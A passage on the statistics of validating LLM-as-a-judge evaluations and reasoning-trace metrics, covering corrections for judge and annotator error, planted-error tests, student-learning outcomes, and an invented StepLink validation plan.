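Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 40 percent of a model's traces are sound. The judge passes 36 percent of all traces correctly and 18 percent wrongly, for a pass rate of 54 percent. The formula corrects this to (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 40 percent.

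The size of the error depends on the model. If 90 percent of another model's traces are sound, the same judge passes 84 percent of all that model's traces. The judge therefore overrates the weaker model, underrates the stronger one, and reduces the measured difference between them from 50 points to 30.

Correcting for the judge's errors can produce a less precise estimate than leaving the judge out. In the example, suppose experts label 100 sound and 100 unsound traces to estimate the judge's error rates, and the judge then rates an unlimited number of traces. The 95 percent interval for the true share runs from about 30 to 50 percent. If the experts instead graded 200 random traces from the model, without a judge, the interval would run from about 33 to 47 percent.

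Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. None of the seven judges they examined would have improved on using human ratings alone, but Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, though, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to help. According to their formula, a judge equally good at recognizing sound and unsound traces must be right more than about 85 percent of the time for this correction to save any labels.

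Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, examined a correction that makes better use of the human labels. It takes the judge's average score on all traces and adds the average difference between human and judge scores in the human-rated sample. Sunkavalli corrected the essay judge in much the same way. A weight then reduces the judge's influence if its scores are noisy, so that with the best weight the estimate is never less precise than one from human ratings alone. With unlimited judged traces, each human rating is worth

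1 / (1 − *r*²)

ratings, where *r* is the correlation between judge and human scores. At a correlation of 0.73, 200 human ratings do the work of about 430. At 0.50, they do the work of 267.

Dorner and colleagues proved that this factor cannot exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 traces are sound and the judge is wrong about 10 traces. The most useful judge with that many errors would catch all ten unsound traces and wrongly reject ten sound ones. Its verdicts would have a correlation of 0.67 with the truth, giving a factor of 1.8. If it missed five unsound traces and wrongly rejected five sound ones, the factor would be only 1.25. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The method therefore saves least on the newest models, which researchers most want to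 evaluate.

A judge's scores still need correction even when it has a high rate of agreement with people. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 90 percent of traces from each of two models, and 60 percent of the first model's traces are sound and 75 percent of the second's. If all the judge's errors on the first model are wrongful passes and all its errors on the second are wrongful rejections, it will pass 70 percent of the first model's traces and 65 percent of the second's, ranking the weaker model higher.

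The same idea can correct the correlation between a metric and a judge, because a covariance is also an average:

covariance of metric and experts = covariance of metric and judge − covariance of metric and the judge's error

The judge's error is the judge's score minus the expert's, a measure Nagl and colleagues used for legal exams. Suppose the metric's scores and the experts' ratings both have a standard deviation of 1, so their covariance equals their correlation. If the metric has a covariance of 0.50 with the judge's scores on 2,000 traces, and of 0.20 with the judge's error on the 200 traces that experts also rated, the corrected correlation between the metric and the experts is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

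These methods assume that the judge makes the same kinds of errors in the human-rated sample as elsewhere. Lee and colleagues' formula allows the sample to contain a larger share of unsound traces than the test set, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The method that Dorner and colleagues studied needs a random sample. Neither method works if the judge is lenient with one model and the sample comes from another, so experts should rate some traces from every model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a variant that allows the judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output.

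The number of ratings needed depends on their purpose. Ryan and colleagues found that AutoMetrics composites stopped improving after about 80 human-rated examples. That was enough to choose and weight the features, but not to measure precisely how good the resulting composite is. With 80 independent traces, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.50 runs from 0.31 to 0.65.

### When the human ratings are the weak point

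The correction treats human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the estimated error rates therefore describe how often the judge disagrees with the annotators, not how often it is wrong. Suppose 20 percent of traces are sound, the judge is always right, and the annotators mislabel 5 percent of the traces at random. The annotators will call 23 percent of the traces sound, and the correction will move the judge's figure from the correct 20 percent to 23 percent.

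Researchers can correct for both the annotators' errors and the judge's if they know how often the annotators err and the two sets of errors are independent. Having two experts grade the same traces is a good start, although it will not reveal mistakes that both experts make.

A sample that sounds human-labelled can also include labels from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, experts scored 15 of the 54 code examples used as a reference, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper calls this a real weakness, because most of its agreement figures compare a judge with another model.

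Sometimes a trace has no single correct rating. If a proof skips a routine step, one expert may call it complete and another may not, and both can defend their answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish forced-choice ratings, where the rater picks one option, from response sets, where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

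Forcing human raters to choose pass or fail can make the worse judge look better. Suppose 60 of 100 traces are clear cases and the other 40 could reasonably pass or fail, but the raters, when forced to choose, fail all 40. Judge A is right about all 60 clear cases and passes the other 40, so it agrees with the raters 60 percent of the time. Judge B is right about only 50 of the clear cases but fails the other 40, so it agrees 90 percent of the time. The standard method selects judge B because it has the higher agreement, even though it got 10 clear cases wrong and all of judge A's ratings were defensible.

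Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The usual method selected a judge that performed as much as 34 percent worse than the one they selected after allowing for more than one defensible rating of a comment. The problem is probably smaller for arithmetic, because whether a sum is wrong is less open to interpretation than whether a comment is toxic. It could be just as large for ratings such as "clear" or "sufficiently justified". Letting experts mark more than one grade or adding a "could be either" option is an easy remedy.

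### Planting errors in good traces

Researchers can avoid some arguments about the right rating by damaging a good trace. They may not know exactly what score the damaged version deserves, but it should be lower than the original's.

Ryan and colleagues measured sensitivity and stability. Sensitivity is the share of damaged outputs that score lower than the original. Stability is 1 minus the average change in score after edits that should not affect quality, such as rephrasing or reordering. Chen and colleagues' invariance and sensitivity test does something similar for a judge's verdicts, and in both cases the two figures are informative only together. A high sensitivity in Ryan and colleagues' measure can also come from tiny differences, because a drop from 0.80 to 0.79 counts as much as a larger one.

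The AutoMetrics composites scored damaged outputs lower than the originals in 81.0 to 97.8 percent of cases on three tasks: simplifying sentences, answering as a chatbot and planning travel. Random scoring would do so in 50 percent of cases. However, a language model designed and applied the damage, and the composites consist partly of language model ratings. If models tend to damage text in ways that other models easily notice, this test would overstate how well the composites detect natural errors.

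Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested their automated rater on reasoning traces they had damaged by hand. The rater was Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to score traces from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). They took a good solution to a chemistry problem and made several worse versions. To lower legibility, they replaced explanations with flowery nonsense and eventually random characters. To lower coverage, they removed more and more of the working. The rater's scores matched the ones they expected, but they had used the same examples to improve the prompt, so this was not an independent test.

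They then damaged a larger set of traces on difficult questions, using simple codes, invented languages and deleted paragraphs. Legibility fell from almost 100 percent of the maximum to between 0 and 50 percent. Deleting paragraphs lowered coverage but often left legibility high. This is useful discriminant evidence, because many judges' ratings of separate qualities all move together. Gemini made some of the edits, such as the invented languages, and a Gemini model also rated the results. This overlap does not affect the coded text or the randomly deleted paragraphs.

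Detecting severe damage is a fairly easy test for a rater. When Emmons and colleagues rated ordinary traces from five models, every model averaged above 95 percent, so the rater would need to detect much smaller flaws to tell the models apart. They repeated the ratings with Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the rater favoured its own traces, and found similar results. Both raters are Gemini models, so this check could not rule out a preference for traces from Gemini models in general.

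In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) planted subtler errors in 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". In the first test, judges received the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, they received the whole solution and had to name the faulty step. Mittal and Arike also ran both tests on the original solutions to count false alarms.

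| Judge | Altered steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Faulty step located | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

When false alarms are counted, o4-mini is clearly a better judge of single steps than DeepSeek-V3.1, which would look best if they were ignored. On whole solutions, GPT-4.1 reported an error in 89.3 percent of the altered solutions but also in 54.9 percent of the sound ones. If one solution in five contained an error, only about 29 percent of the solutions it flagged would contain one.

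In these tests, Mittal and Arike left the steps after the altered one unchanged, so the rest of the solution contradicts it. When a model makes a mistake on its own, it usually carries the mistake into later steps, which removes that clue.

In a third test, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10 and 70 percent of the middle steps and had the judges rate coverage on Emmons and colleagues' scale. GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, supplied the reference scores after seeing the full solution and the deleted steps. With 70 percent of the middle steps gone, the reference scores averaged 2.17 out of 4, while the judges' average ratings ranged from 2.91 to 3.29. Mittal and Arike see no strong sign that GPT-4.1 benefited from having both roles, because o4-mini's ratings were closer to the reference scores than GPT-4.1's own. But OpenAI made both models, so o4-mini may have benefited too. More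 convincing evidence, which doesn't depend on the reference scores, is that the judges' average ratings fell by only 0.6 to 0.9 points when deletions rose from 10 to 70 percent. Some of the deleted steps may have been unnecessary, but it is unlikely that most were.

### Answers, checked proofs and students

Some outcomes can be checked without a judge. The easiest to check is whether the final answer is correct, but a correct answer can come from invalid reasoning, as o3's often did in the study by Dekoninck and colleagues. A metric that predicts whether the answer is correct may therefore add little to checking the answer directly.

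For mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean provides a stricter outcome. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved, so confident wording has no effect. Most traces are in ordinary language, however, so someone has to translate them into Lean's language first. A model doing the translation may repair a gap in the argument without reporting it, or may fail to translate a sound argument. A checked proof is therefore good evidence for the original trace only if the translation is faithful, and a failed attempt is weak evidence against it. It makes sense to have people compare a sample of translations with the originals.

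Another outcome is how much a model learns from a trace written by another model. When TRACE was used as a training reward, the model was instead rewarded for its own solutions. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. They trained five student models separately on each teacher's solutions and tested them on four sets of competition-style problems. They did this three times, for a total of 165 training runs.

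They also scored each teacher's solutions on several measures and calculated how well each measure predicted the students' later accuracy. In a second experiment, they used some of the measures to pick one of 33 solutions to each problem, then trained the students on those solutions. The table shows the absolute value of the average rank correlation from the first experiment and the students' average accuracy in the second, both calculated from the published results for the five students.

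| Measure | Correlation with students' accuracy | Accuracy after selecting by this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0.33 | – |
| Quality according to a language model judge | 0.52 | 48.5% |
| Length | 0.53 | 44.5% |
| Rule-based quality | 0.65 | 47.8% |
| Rank-surprisal ratio | 0.86 | 51.3% |
| Random choice | – | 44.0% |

The rule-based score, which depends on word frequencies, predicted student accuracy better than the judge's ratings did, with a correlation of 0.65 against 0.52. This lead is uncertain because each correlation compares only 11 sets of solutions. For a single student, the 95 percent interval would be roughly 0.08 to 0.90 for the rule-based score and −0.12 to 0.85 for the judge. In the second experiment, the judge did slightly better than the rule-based score. The judge may be less useful for ranking teachers than for choosing between solutions to the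 same problem.

The rank-surprisal ratio is Yang and colleagues' own metric. For each token in a solution, they find its rank among the student's predictions and its surprisal, which is higher the less probability the student assigned to the token. They divide the sum of the ranks, each capped at 100, by the sum of the surprisals. A low ratio means the student would probably not have written the solution, but the tokens were still among its more likely options. The value of 0.86 may be partly due to tuning, since a cap of 50 gives 0.70. The second experiment is better evidence for the metric because it involved new training runs.

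How much a student model learns from a solution is an imperfect measure of the solution's reasoning quality because it also depends on the student. DeepSeek-R1's solutions ranked second of 11 sets in usefulness for Llama-3.1-8B but seventh for Qwen-2.5-3B. GPT-OSS-120B answered 88 percent of the test problems correctly, yet its solutions produced the second-worst results for all five students. Four of the students were Qwen models, which may learn more easily from solutions in a familiar style. Student learning is useful for choosing training data, but it cannot show on its own that one argument is sounder than another.

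### A validation plan for an invented metric

Suppose a team has built StepLink, an invented composite metric for mathematical traces. It combines the share of steps that use an earlier result, the share of equations that a program can confirm, and a penalty for repeated text. The team claims that StepLink measures whether the reasoning is sound, and does so better than trace length. Before collecting data, the team fixes the weights and writes down which results would count against this claim.

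Four models each write one trace per problem for 300 new problems, from easy to hard, which gives 1,200 traces. The team picks 100 problems at random, and two experts grade all four traces for each. They grade soundness and clarity separately from 1 to 5, and may mark two neighbouring grades if both are defensible. They don't know which model wrote a trace or how StepLink scored it. Three judges from different developers, none of which was used to label data for StepLink, rate all 1,200 traces.

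The main result is the correlation between StepLink scores and the experts' soundness grades, after subtracting each problem's average from both. For a correlation of 0.40, the 95 percent interval would be 0.31 to 0.48 if all 400 graded traces were independent, or 0.22 to 0.55 if the team cautiously counted each problem as a single data point. A cluster bootstrap would give a better interval once the data exist. The team also repeats the calculation after subtracting each model's average. To estimate the correlation expected by chance, the team shuffles the grades among traces on the same problem, a variant of RECOM's random pairing.

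For the planted errors, a mathematician takes 100 traces that both experts consider sound and writes two new versions of each. One introduces a wrong step and carries its consequences through to the end, and the other rewords the trace without changing its content. StepLink should give the version with the error the lower score. Because both versions are edited, StepLink cannot pass the test just by reacting to any edit.

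| Comparison | Result that would count against StepLink |
|---|---|
| StepLink and soundness grades, on the same problem | The 95 percent interval includes zero |
| The same, using only traces with correct answers | The correlation almost disappears |
| StepLink and trace length as predictors of soundness | StepLink has no clear lead |
| Soundness grades and clarity grades | StepLink follows clarity at least as closely |
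| 100 pairs of wrong and reworded traces | The wrong version scores lower in fewer than 80 |

The team uses the judges' ratings, which are not on this list, to make the estimates more precise, with a correction based on the traces that the experts graded.

Suppose StepLink correlates 0.55 with the judges' average rating over all 1,200 traces, and 0.35 when the team compares traces on the same problem. Its correlation with the experts' soundness grades is 0.12, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.31, and it scores the wrong version lower in 58 of the 100 pairs. Random scores would do at least that well about 7 percent of the time. A larger expert sample might reveal a weak relation to soundness, but the planted errors show that StepLink often misses a mistake that ruins the proof. The team could offer StepLink as a low-compute way to predict these three judges' ratings, but would have to withdraw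 the claim that it measures sound reasoning.
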